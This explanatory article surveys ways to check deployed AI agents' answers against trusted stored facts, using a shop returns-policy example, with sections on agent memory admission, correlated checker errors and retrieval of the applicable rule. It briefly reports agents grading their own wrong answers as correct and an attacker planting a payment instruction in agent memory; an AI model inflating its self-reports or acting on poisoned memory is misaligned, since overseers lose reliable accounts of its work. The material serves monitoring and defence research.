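# Checking AI agents' answers against trusted stored facts when the correct answers are unknown

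## How an answer can be shown wrong without an answer key

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks. A shop may use one to handle returns, or a law firm may use one to draft letters. Developers can test an agent before release on questions whose answers they already know. Once it is in use, customers ask the questions, and no one has written down the right answers. The operator collects thousands of answers but hardly any ground-truth labels, which are reliable records of whether an answer was right or wrong.

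An agent's answer can be shown wrong without an answer key if it contradicts an anchor, meaning a stored fact, rule or record that deserves more trust than the answer. A detector can compare each answer with an anchor and raise an alarm when the two cannot both be true. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe an AI-drafted outreach message from their own work that credited an attorney with an appellate decision. The attorney had written about the case but never litigated it. The sentence read naturally, and their checking software flagged it only after the message went out. An anchor listing the lawyers who argued the case would have exposed the error.

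### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty decades before language models. They call anything that can tell whether a program's output is correct an oracle, and they call the lack of a practical one the oracle problem. Large numerical simulations have this problem because nobody can work out the expected result by other means. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* argues that full oracles are the exception and that testers mostly rely on partial oracles, which can reject some wrong outputs without supplying the right one. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of multiplying 1.465732 by 2.74312. Few people know the answer offhand, but anyone can tell that 7,000,000 is wrong.

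The term "partial oracle" has two meanings. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), use it for an oracle that can answer questions about only some inputs. Just and Schweiggert, in *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles*, use it for an oracle that checks only necessary conditions, which must hold if the output is right but may also hold when it is wrong. Their simplest example is the sine function, for which sin(−x) = −sin(x). A program that violates this equation must be faulty, and a tester can establish this without knowing the correct value of either sine. But a faulty program can also satisfy the equation, for example by returning double the true sine for every input.

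An anchor applies to only some questions, and even then it may cover only part of the answer. A returns policy has no bearing on a question about battery life, and an answer about returns can agree with the policy but still be wrong about something the policy doesn't cover.

Definitions from Barr and colleagues make the asymmetry precise. Let G be the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and let D be the oracle a tester actually has. D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything D accepts is correct. D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that D accepts everything that is correct. If D is complete, any answer it rejects must be wrong, so a check meant to catch wrong answers needs to be complete. The sine equation is complete but not sound, so passing it does not prove that an answer is correct.

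In practice completeness can fail too, and a check may reject a correct answer. Kaner, following the tester Doug Hoffman, points out that nobody can write down everything about the state of a system when a test begins. Hoffman's example is a test that expects a network printer to produce a page within one minute. Another computer has just sent the printer a long document, so the page comes out late and the test fails, although the printer worked correctly. Similarly, if a shop extended its returns period for the holidays but forgot to update the stored policy, an agent's correct answer would raise an alarm. A contradiction proves an answer wrong only if the anchor is true and applies to the case.

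### Four steps from an answer to an alarm

Suppose a shop keeps its policies in a file, the policy store. Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery, or 14 days for opened electronics. Refunds go to the original means of payment. The file has no rule on who pays for return shipping. When the shop's support agent contradicts the file, the file takes precedence because the shop decides its own policy.

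A customer writes that her headphones arrived 20 days ago and that she has opened the box and does not like them. The agent replies that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, so she can still send them back. It adds that return shipping is free and that the refund will go to the card she paid with.

The first step splits this reply into claims, each a single checkable statement. The reply contains four claims, which need to be checked separately because two are false and one is true. Hobbs and Hinson's software similarly breaks a claim into smaller parts, asks more than one model about each part using a question with a fixed set of answers, and accepts the claim only if its parts hold. Each claim must also include the context needed to check it. "You can still send them back" can't be checked until the detector replaces "them" with opened headphones that arrived 20 days ago.

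In the second step, the detector looks for an anchor that applies to each claim. Two lines of the policy look relevant to the claim that this customer can still return her headphones, and they lead to opposite results. She has ten days left under the 30-day rule but is six days late under the rule for opened electronics. The narrower rule applies, but the detector needs facts from outside the policy to select it. The order record gives the product and the delivery date, and the customer's message is the only evidence that she opened the box.

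The third step is to compare the claim with the anchor. They contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same thing, at the same time and under the same conditions. "Sixty days" and "thirty days" conflict here because the agent's rule would let the customer return a sweater on day 45 and the shop's rule would not. But different numbers do not always conflict. If the policy had promised *at least* 30 days, both statements could have been true.

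The fourth step returns one of three outcomes for each claim.

| Claim in the reply | Anchor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The shop accepts returns for 60 days | General rule: 30 days from delivery | Contradicts |
| This customer can still return her headphones | Opened electronics: 14 days; delivery was 20 days ago | Contradicts |
| Return shipping is free | None in the policy store | No verdict |
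| The refund will go to the card she used | Refunds go to the original means of payment | Agrees |

One contradiction is enough to raise an alarm about the whole answer.

"No verdict" means the detector has not established whether the shop charges for return labels, though the shop may well do so. This result is easy to mistake for a pass, and tests of fact-checking software often leave it out. The benchmark that Hobbs and Hinson used labels every claim as either supported by its source document or not, so a claim that contradicts the document gets the same label as a claim the document doesn't address. That is reasonable for grading summaries, which should add nothing to their source. In a live shop, it would set off an alarm each time the agent mentioned something true that nobody had entered in the policy store.

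An answer marked "agrees" can also mislead. If the agent had told this customer only that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, the claim would have matched the general rule word for word, but she would still have posted headphones that the shop was going to refuse.

### Why the agent needs checking even with the policy in its prompt

Giving the agent the policy before it answers helps. Many systems do this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents relevant to the question and puts them in the model's input. But language models often add details that the supplied documents do not support, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

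A public leaderboard gives some idea of how often models add information that isn't in their source. Vectara, which sells software for detecting such additions, tells each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles, using only the article itself for each summary. Vectara's own detection model then scores every summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, meaning that the summary departs from its source. The published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles that the model declines to summarise.

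Hobbs and Hinson report that, as of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent. Newer models did not reliably do better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent, lower than all four. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures are evidence that a correct document in the model's input does not guarantee an answer that keeps to it. They do not measure the error rate of a shop's support agent. Some of the articles are very long and about half are complex (one is a manual for a signal processor), whereas a returns policy takes up a few lines. The rate also depends on the verdicts of a detection model that makes mistakes. And a summary can depart from its source by adding something true, or something the source does not address,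 which the four-step detector would label "no verdict". Even a model that always kept to its source could give wrong answers if the shop had left last year's policy in the prompt.

### Comparing the agent's answers with one another

An operator can catch some errors without any trusted stored facts. The simplest method is a self-consistency check, in which the operator asks the agent the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning.

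Metamorphic testing, which comes from software testing, is a more general version of the idea. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, trace it to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen and colleagues. The tester changes the input, runs the program again and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, a tester who doesn't know whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12) can also compute sin(π − 12) and compare the two, because sin(x) always equals sin(π − x). Search engines allow a looser test, since adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. Google passed when Segura and colleagues tried this, returning about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing".

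AgentStatus, a company that sells outside validation of AI agents, applies the method to an agent that tells one caller the refund period is 30 days and another that it is 60. The operator can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the policy. The company says most wrong answers in live use are inconsistent in this way, but offers no data. It acknowledges that an agent that gives every caller the same wrong answer, however the caller phrases the question, passes every such comparison.

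Repeating a question rarely exposes an error that the agent makes almost every time. Suppose that the agent wrongly answers "60 days" with probability p and correctly answers "30 days" otherwise, independently each time. The answers to five repeats of the question will disagree with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. This is about 67 percent if the agent is wrong four times in five, and about 5 percent if it is wrong 99 times in 100. If the agent is always wrong, the answers will never disagree, however many times the operator asks. Comparing each answer with the policy catches every "60 days" regardless of p, provided that the detector finds the right rule and reads it correctly. This matters because stable errors have ordinary causes, such as an outdated policy in the agent's instructions.

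However, the two approaches are less distinct than AgentStatus presents them. Metamorphic testing requires someone who knows the subject to identify a property that correct outputs must have. A tester at the shop might require that the agent always quote a shorter returns period for opened headphones than for a sweater. An agent that answered "60 days" to everything would fail, even though its answers were stable. The tester could only have taken this requirement from the returns policy, so it is itself an anchor, a stored rule that the shop trusts more than the agent. It is a weak anchor, because an agent that quoted 60 days for sweaters and 28 for opened headphones would satisfy it and be wrong about both.

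Comparing answers with one another can reveal errors that the anchor check misses when the shop has stored no relevant fact. If the agent tells one customer that return shipping is free and tells the next that it costs eight dollars, the operator learns that something is wrong, but not which answer to correct. The anchor check cannot judge either answer. It can catch errors only within its coverage, which is the share of answers for which an applicable anchor exists and the detector finds it.

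AgentStatus recommends extending coverage by turning each stable error into a rule as soon as somebody discovers it. In the headphones example, someone at the shop would write down who pays for return shipping. AgentStatus also recommends having experts grade a small sample of answers to estimate how many such errors remain.

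## What makes a stored fact more trustworthy than the answer

Once someone at the shop records who pays for return shipping, the detector treats that record as correct whenever the agent's answer differs from it. Whether the record deserves that trust depends on where it came from. If the manager who sets the shipping policy wrote it, it is authoritative. But if a new employee copied it from the agent's last chat with a customer, it is only the agent's own answer stored in a second place. If that answer was wrong, the detector will mark it "agrees" every time the agent repeats it.

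In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) review 83 software-testing studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. They classify the studies by where each verdict gets its authority, meaning what a tester would cite to defend a pass or a fail. Their running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If it returns "false" for 1900, a tester might defend that result by citing the calendar rule, a second program written by someone else, an earlier version of the same program, or a person's judgment. The tester might also have only a language model's knowledge of leap years to cite. In 35 of the studies, the authority was a written description of what the program should do. In 17, it was the program's existing code or tests, which can expose later changes but not a bug that is already there. In another 17, it was only the model's own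 knowledge.

The review separates this source of authority from the mechanism that produces the verdict. "LLM as a judge", the usual name for having a language model grade an output, describes a mechanism. In the 22 reviewed studies that use it, the judge might rely on a specification, on criteria a person supplied, or on nothing outside the model, so two alarms can look identical but deserve very different amounts of trust. Mughal and Bilal argue for their ranking of sources on conceptual grounds and did not measure it. They accept that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested second program.

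### Six kinds of anchor

An agent's operator has a different stock of evidence from a software tester's. Most of it falls into six kinds.

| Anchor | Who can write it | What confirms it | How it typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of record (orders, prices, accounts) | Business software, and staff with access | The business acts on it: the till charges the listed price | Someone enters a wrong value, or the world changes and the record does not |
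| Written policy | Whoever has the authority to set it | The decision itself | Exceptions go unwritten, or an old version stays in the file |
| Fact confirmed by a person | A customer, employee or reviewer | That person's knowledge | People misremember, or approve a suggestion without checking it |
| Test or tool result | The software that ran | Running it again | The test passes for a reason unrelated to the claim |
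| Curated document | An editor or subject expert | Its sources and reviewers | It simplifies, gets old, or describes a different product |
| The agent's own earlier note | The agent | Nothing, until outside evidence does | A guess or a rumour becomes a plain statement |

A shop's returns policy is a reliable fact to check answers against because the shop decides what the policy is. Most other stored facts are only records of something, and a record can be wrong.

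The agent's own notes are the weakest anchors, though they can be hard to tell from the others once stored. Many agents periodically condense their conversations into short notes for later use, which developers call consolidation. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how this step turns hearsay into confident fact even without an attacker. For example, a customer's comment, "I think my neighbour got free return shipping," may be recorded as "Return shipping is free." A benchmark in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) labels a note "authority upgraded" when it drops the source or the doubt that should have limited its use. This matters because, according to *Manufactured Confidence*, agents that read the notes respond to confident phrasing and largely ignore who made the claim. The paper proposes keeping the original doubt in the note. It calls this necessary but not sufficient, since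 an agent may overlook the hedge, and also recommends a second source.

A note that was correct when the agent wrote it can later become false. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent's note about which file contains a piece of software. After programmers reorganise the project, the note is wrong but is just as easy to find and worded just as confidently. Gu concludes that the system should decide how far to trust a note when retrieving it, and should check it against the current environment.

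### How a note becomes trusted

Admission is the decision to accept a fact into the trusted store. Researchers also call this promotion when the fact was already in the system as an unverified note.

The simplest rules for admitting a fact depend on where it came from. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a memory library that never presents a claim as fact if its only support is third-party text, such as an incoming email, though it may show the claim marked as unverified. A note that combines several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one, so an agent can't turn a stranger's claim into a trusted fact by summarising it together with something reliable. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the memories of different agents, similarly admits a claim from a low-authority store to a high-authority one only as a candidate.

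Other designs judge a fact by its evidence. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) judges evidence by whether the system can verify it, regardless of the source's reputation. The system may display a tool's report that it cannot verify, but it cannot use that report to promote a note. *The accuracy promise*, from the database company SurrealDB, explains that the company's agent memory keeps two separate figures for each fact, one for the source's authority and one for confidence that the software extracted the fact correctly. Both are necessary because a model can misread even an authoritative policy.

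When the evidence is unclear, *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) excludes beliefs and unverified facts but keeps constraints and current preferences. Exclusion is the right default for anchors. If the shop leaves out a doubtful fact about shipping, the detector returns "no verdict" on shipping questions, whereas admitting the fact when it is false will make the detector flag correct answers and mark wrong ones "agrees".

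Repetition can be misleading evidence for promoting a claim to a trusted fact. If five agents record the same claim, they may have discovered it independently, or they may all have read one outdated note. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) tested how often this difference matters. Their system, GovMem, gathers similar observations into a candidate note. It groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, and does not count them as independent support. It then looks for counterevidence and checks whether the note applies as widely as its wording suggests, before promoting the note, rejecting it or sending it to a person.

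Qi, Xu and Li generated test cases that mixed sound notes with copied, outdated, malicious and overly broad ones. They measured the false-promotion rate, the share of promoted notes that should not have been promoted. Promoting whatever agents repeated gave a rate of 0.597. Counting distinct sources did no better, at 0.625, since sources with different names can still share a prompt or a tool. GovMem had a rate of 0.040, promoted 96 percent of the sound notes and sent 15.1 percent of candidates to a person. However, the researchers acknowledge that they designed the flawed notes around the same signals that GovMem looks for.

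It did worse on real records. The researchers took 120 candidate notes from the logs and reports of their own project, labelled them by hand, and compared several rules.

| Promotion rule | False-promotion rate | Sound notes promoted | Candidates sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Distinct sources and matching scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
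| Send every candidate with dependent evidence to a person | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

GovMem's 3.2 percent rate reflects one bad note among the 31 it promoted. On the 35 candidates held out from development, the rate was 11.1 percent. A simple rule that sends every candidate with dependent evidence to a person was practically as safe, promoted twice as many sound notes and needed less review. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from simply detecting that evidence is dependent.

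A harder test used public logs from coding agents. The researchers picked 133 candidate notes, including 11 that had passed their automatic verification step and 72 that an earlier version of their policy had promoted. Human reviewers found none of them safe to promote automatically. All 11 "verified" notes failed, usually because the supposed verification was routine output from a testing tool, a list of files, or the agent's own account of its debugging. The two reviewers gave the same label to only 78 notes before they discussed their differences, but they mostly disagreed about whether to reject a note or keep it for review, and they never both wanted to promote the same note.

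For a shop with a few dozen policy facts, reading every candidate fact takes a person little work. It becomes a serious burden when agents write thousands of notes a day. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports that shortcuts based on agreement, consistency or source authority each let some falsehoods into shared memory. Counting independent sources helps when the system can identify them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of monitors that approve payments. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4 percent.

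A more elaborate safeguard is to have a language model inspect the evidence behind each lesson an agent draws from a task. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate websites, command lines and code repositories. After each task, the model scores the work from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson will carry over to other tasks. The system converts these scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. A lesson becomes active only if the average reaches 0.70 and the system's confidence reaches 0.60. Otherwise the system rejects the lesson, keeps it as provisional, or stores it as a warning. In one example, an agent edited the first row of a sorted table and the website confirmed the change, but the agent had never checked that the row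 belonged to the right user, so the system stored a warning to check the row's identity.

The researchers then inspected 800 of the verifier's decisions by hand and found 60 false accepts. Later safeguards kept 38 of these lessons from becoming active. Agents were likely to use a bad lesson once it was active. They retrieved 18 of the remaining 22, and 12 influenced an action. Six were associated with a failed task. A separate comparison of nearly 52,000 decisions with official benchmark results showed that the verifier had judged 9.3 percent of failed tasks complete. Most of these memories are lessons about how to do things, so the figures don't apply directly to a store of shop policies. But the provisional state would suit such a store well, because a reviewer could see a doubtful fact before it could trigger an alarm.

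### When the checker makes the agent's mistakes

GPT-5.5 did fairly well as a judge of candidate notes, and a second language model is cheap to put between an agent's answer and the trusted store. But it is much less useful if it tends to be wrong on the same questions as the agent. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, work out the condition a checker has to meet. They study agents that save each past answer with a quality score and consult those answers on similar tasks.

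For each saved answer, let U be the truth, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let r be the grade the agent gave itself and V the score from a checker. The self-grade bias b and the verifier error ν are

b = r − U and ν = V − U.

Suppose the agent wrongly told a customer that the shop accepts returns for 60 days and graded its answer correct. Then U = 0 and r = 1, so b = 1. A second model that makes the same mistake gives V = 1, so ν = 1, and replacing the agent's grade with the checker's changes nothing. A checker that reads the policy file gives V = 0, so ν = 0 and the score falls.

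The error-independence condition has two parts. Across many saved answers, V must correlate strongly with U, and ν must correlate only weakly with b. To see why the second part matters, suppose the system moves each stored score a fraction α of the way from r towards V. The new bias is (1 − α)b + αν. Now split the checker's error into a part that repeats the agent's and a part that does not, ν = βb + η, where η is uncorrelated with b. The variance of the new bias is

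Var(b′) = (1 − α(1 − β))² Var(b) + α² Var(η).

If the checker adds no noise of its own, moving halfway towards its scores (α = ½) removes three quarters of the variance when β = 0, but only 19 percent when β = 0.8. When β = 1, the first bracket equals 1 for every α, so none of the original variance is removed and any noise from the checker adds to it. The formula concerns variance because the harm comes from uneven inflation. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the ranking of the answers unchanged.

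Asadolahi and colleagues tested several checkers on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote and graded. The model's grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth. The last column of the table shows how much that correlation changed after each checker lowered the grades it flagged as too high.

| Checker | Correlation of its error with the agent's bias | Correlation of its score with the truth | Change after correction |
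|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Same model, told to be adversarial | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Checker that retrieves outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

The GPT-5.4 models come from a different developer, OpenAI, and the largest is stronger than the agent it checked. The checkers tracked the truth better as they got larger, but the two larger ones shared more of the agent's errors than the smallest did. Combining them did not help either, since they were right only 21 percent of the time when all three agreed on a verdict. The checker that looked for outside evidence did far better, though factual questions suit a checker that can look things up.

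The error correlations need careful interpretation because both errors subtract the same U. Even two graders scoring independently at random would have positively correlated errors. The changes in the last column don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

These models date from between October 2025 and March 2026, but other experiments show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge in September and found that their errors were correlated, even when the researchers used each vendor's higher tier. *Pramana* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. As *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out, using a model from a different developer does not guarantee different errors, so an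 operator has to measure the overlap. Giving the checker new evidence is more dependable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the agent did not use, and *JuryProbe* (2026) checks a panel's riskier approvals against evidence.

An agent's mistakes in grading its own answers do more harm when it stores and reuses the grades than in a one-off test. Asadolahi and colleagues measured this on the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent must turn questions into database queries. Before writing each query, their agent looked at four similar past queries and the grades it had given them. It had approved 90 percent of its correct queries but also 76 percent of its wrong ones. The agent got 32 percent of new queries wrong when the retrieved examples were sound, and 61 percent wrong when all four were wrong queries it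 had approved. With a constant error rate of 32 percent, about 28 percent of the approved queries would have been wrong. The actual figure was 42 percent, because bad examples led to more bad queries.

The researchers' correction, called LUCID, lowers the stored grade of any query that fails one of three checks. A query fails if it crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice; if it returns nothing when the question expects an answer; or if it searches for a name or other specific value that does not appear in the question, which suggests the agent copied it from an old example. About 90 percent of the queries LUCID flagged were wrong, compared with 46 percent of all stored queries, but it missed many other incorrect queries.

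The agent answered 56.9 percent of the questions correctly with LUCID, 54.0 percent when it relied on its own grades, and 52.4 percent with no memory. These are averages over two runs, in which LUCID's advantage over self-grading was 1.9 and 3.9 points. Self-graded memory therefore added 1.6 points, and cleaning it raised the gain to 4.5. Not all of the checks are anchors, however, since a crash or an empty result suggests that a query is wrong without any stored fact about the right answer. The BIRD result is evidence for using checks whose errors differ from the agent's, but it doesn't show how much a policy file or an order database would add.

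### Trust for each kind of fact

An anchor can also fail the independence condition. Suppose the shop includes its policy file in the agent's instructions and gives the detector the same file. The detector can still catch the agent misreading the file or adding to it. But if the file contains last year's policy, the agent and the anchor will have the same error. An anchor from a separate source, such as the refund rules in the payment system, might expose it.

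An operator has to judge a source's reliability separately for each kind of fact it stores. A shop's product database may be authoritative on prices, because the till charges the price stored there, so an agent that quotes a different price is almost certainly wrong. The same database may be unreliable on stock, because its stock figure is an estimate of what is on the shelf, and a theft or a box in the wrong aisle makes it false. If the agent tells a customer that an item has sold out and the database shows two left, the agent may be right, perhaps because an employee has just checked the shelf.

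The same difficulty arises in research on personal assistants. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) studies assistants that draw on several records of a person's life, such as profiles, plans, self-reports and device logs. It treats each type of source as distorting particular facts in a particular direction, which a single reliability score per source would not capture. SurrealDB's default trust figure has this limitation because it applies to a whole stream of information, such as curated documents or casual conversation. A shop using it would need to set separate trust levels for price and stock.

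The headphones case from the previous section also shows that a single source can be reliable for some facts but not others. The order record is enough to establish what the customer bought, but the carrier's tracking data is better evidence of the delivery date than the shop's estimate. The customer's message is good evidence that she opened the box, but if she also wrote that she had 60 days to send it back, that would not be evidence of the return period.

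## Finding the trusted fact that applies to an answer

An authoritative fact doesn't help if the detector applies it to the wrong answer. Suppose the agent tells the customer with the opened headphones that she is too late to return them. The agent is right, but a detector that picks the general 30-day rule instead of the 14-day rule for opened electronics will raise a false alarm. If the agent had wrongly told her she could still return them, the same detector would have marked the answer "agrees". Both errors come from choosing the wrong anchor. The 30-day rule is true and the comparison is sound, so improving either would not prevent these errors.

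The search can also fail to find any applicable fact. If a customer calls her headphones "cans" and the search finds no rule about cans, the check returns no verdict, and a wrong answer is sent without being flagged.

Both failures happen before the detector compares the answer with the anchor. To avoid them, the detector has to work out what the answer claims, which thing and property the claim is about, and whether its time, place and conditions fit the anchor.

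### Claims that keep their context

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that extracts claims one sentence at a time. A language model first removes anything that can't be checked, such as an opinion. It then tries to resolve ambiguous words using the question and the surrounding sentences. In "They will update the policy next year", for example, it has to work out who "they" are, which policy they mean and which year is next. If readers would probably still disagree about the meaning, Claimify drops the sentence. Otherwise it splits the sentence into claims and puts any context it has inferred in brackets, so a reviewer can see which words the agent didn't write.

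A true statement can look false when it is taken out of context. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare and mark the claim false.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured this problem by checking claims from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers against web search results. They checked each claim as extracted and again with any missing context added. About 99 percent of Claimify's claims followed from the original text, but only about 80 percent had adequate context by this test, compared with about 78 percent for the three other extraction methods they tested. Adding the missing context changed the verdict for 11.5 percent of Claimify's claims. The other claims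 that lacked context got the same verdict, but from evidence that didn't support the fuller claim. All the methods used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models may do better.

A manual check in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found more favorable results. Of 410 extracted claims, 409 were faithful to the answer and 397 were understandable on their own. But a claim can be understandable, like the one about John Smith, and still not contain enough information to select the right anchor.

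A more structured format makes missing context easier to notice. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, with optional qualifiers for time, place or condition. For example, France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Without the qualifiers, this claim would contradict a correct figure that includes those departments. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores were slightly closer to human ratings than those of two earlier methods. With its main model, the average error was 0.082, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for the earlier methods.

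A detector can use the same format to compare the customer's case with each rule.

| | Customer's case | General rule | Opened-electronics rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing | Headphones | Any goods | Electronics |
| Property | Time allowed for returns | Time allowed for returns | Time allowed for returns |
| Condition | Opened | None | Opened |
| Time since delivery | 20 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 14 days |

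Headphones are goods, and the general rule has no condition that excludes her case. It is the wrong anchor only because the shop has a narrower rule for the same property. A detector that stops at the first rule that fits will therefore choose the wrong anchor whenever it checks the general rule first.

### Matching the thing, the property and the conditions

Names don't reliably identify the person or product an answer is about. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) reports that FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy, could not properly score biographies that mix up two people with the same name. Such a biography can score well because each sentence is true of one of them. A shop has the same problem when the names of two headphone models differ by one letter, but it can usually identify the right model by taking the product number from the order.

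Sometimes the store has no entry for the subject of an answer. *It's All About the Confidence* (Santini, van Erp and Alam, 2026) studies this problem in historical texts, where software had to link each name to an entry in the public database Wikidata or report that none existed. A language model asked to do both in one step tended to pick an existing entry. Asking it first whether any candidate matched, and only then which one, improved accuracy in all four languages of a newspaper collection where 43 percent of the names had no entry. The same change reduced accuracy in all three languages of a set of classical commentaries where only 2 percent had none, because the model rejected too many correct matches. A shop that adds products faster than it writes rules for them is probably closer to the newspaper case, with many entries missing.

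The stored fact must also describe the same property as the answer. The returns period, the warranty and the time a refund takes to arrive can all be given in days for the same headphones, so a search for "how many days" may return any of them. If the agent correctly says that refunds arrive within five days, comparing that with the returns period of "30 days from delivery" will produce a false alarm.

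Retrieval can also return a fact about the wrong place. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), the system retrieved a West Virginia bill for a question about AI policies in Virginia. A shop that sells in several countries may have returns policies that differ only in the country and the number of days, so the detector should use the country on the order to choose the policy.

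Exceptions are harder to find because they are often in a different part of the document from the rule they limit. *CA-RAG* (2026) describes how standard retrieval finds a general policy on sharing data with third parties but misses its safeguards. One remedy is to link rules to their exceptions in advance. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) did this by running a language model five times over 90 paragraphs of lending policy. Of the 37 distinct rules it extracted, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. The model also proposed 28 links between rules and exceptions beyond the explicit ones, and many proved valid. The model could still make the same mistake in every run, but a person can review 37 rules once. If the shop's policy store has such a link, any search that finds the 30-day rule will also return the rule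 for opened electronics.

A checker cannot tell whether a stored fact applies to an answer if the fact was saved without its conditions. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker plants a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the end date and follows them in July. A shop could create the same problem without an attacker by storing "returns accepted for 60 days" without noting that the offer covered only December orders.

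### Old and new versions of the same fact

A store that keeps history may contain several versions of one fact, all with the right subject and property. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests how often search returns the current version. Its "anchor" is a subject's full name in a statement, so its "anchor-free" results are for statements with shortened names, not for missing trusted facts.

The benchmark contains 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team or a company's chair. Murshed used 424 to tune the methods and the other 468 to test them. Each method received the versions of a fact in chronological order and then had to answer a question such as "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" The correct answer was the value Wikidata listed for the final year.

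The most common search method converts texts into lists of numbers and finds the stored statement whose numbers are closest to those of the question. When both outdated and current versions of a fact were stored, this method ranked an outdated version first for 53.0 percent of the questions and the current one first for 46.4 percent. This is close to chance because statements such as "Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" are about equally similar to a question about Sagan's team. Choosing the newer of the two closest results gave the current version for 92.5 percent of the questions. For the 45 facts with at least three versions, however, it did so only 53.3 percent of the time, since the current version might not be among the two closest results.

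Another approach is to check whether each new statement concerns a fact already in the store and, if so, overwrite the old version. Exact-name matching looks for the subject's full name. A fuzzy linker compares groups of three letters, so it can connect "Ebrard" with "Marcelo Ebrard". The entity linker in Murshed's test also had a list of every short name in use. Murshed ran each method with full names throughout, and again with short names in later statements wherever the subject had one.

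| Method | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search alone | 0.464 | 0.111 |
| Similarity search, then the newest of the top results | 0.925 | 0.737 |
| Overwrite if similar enough | 0.859 | 0.513 |
| Overwrite on exact name | 0.972 | 0.169 |
| Overwrite with fuzzy linker | 0.968 | 0.714 |
| Overwrite with entity linker | 0.972 | 0.776 |
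| Fuzzy linker on statements and questions | 0.989 | 0.831 |
| Entity linker on statements and questions | 0.994 | 0.912 |

Exact-name matching looks nearly perfect when people use full names, but it treats a short name such as "Ebrard" as a new person. The old version of a fact then stays in the store beside the new one, which happened to 89 percent of the facts.

Overwriting is write-side matching, which happens when a fact enters the store. Read-side matching identifies the subject of the question and looks up that subject's entry directly, so the question doesn't have to resemble the stored sentence. The two solve different problems. With short names, read-side matching by fuzzy linker put the current version first 83.1 percent of the time, but the top five results included an outdated version for 98 percent of the questions. Adding write-side matching cut that 98 percent to 3 percent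 and didn't change how often the current version came first.

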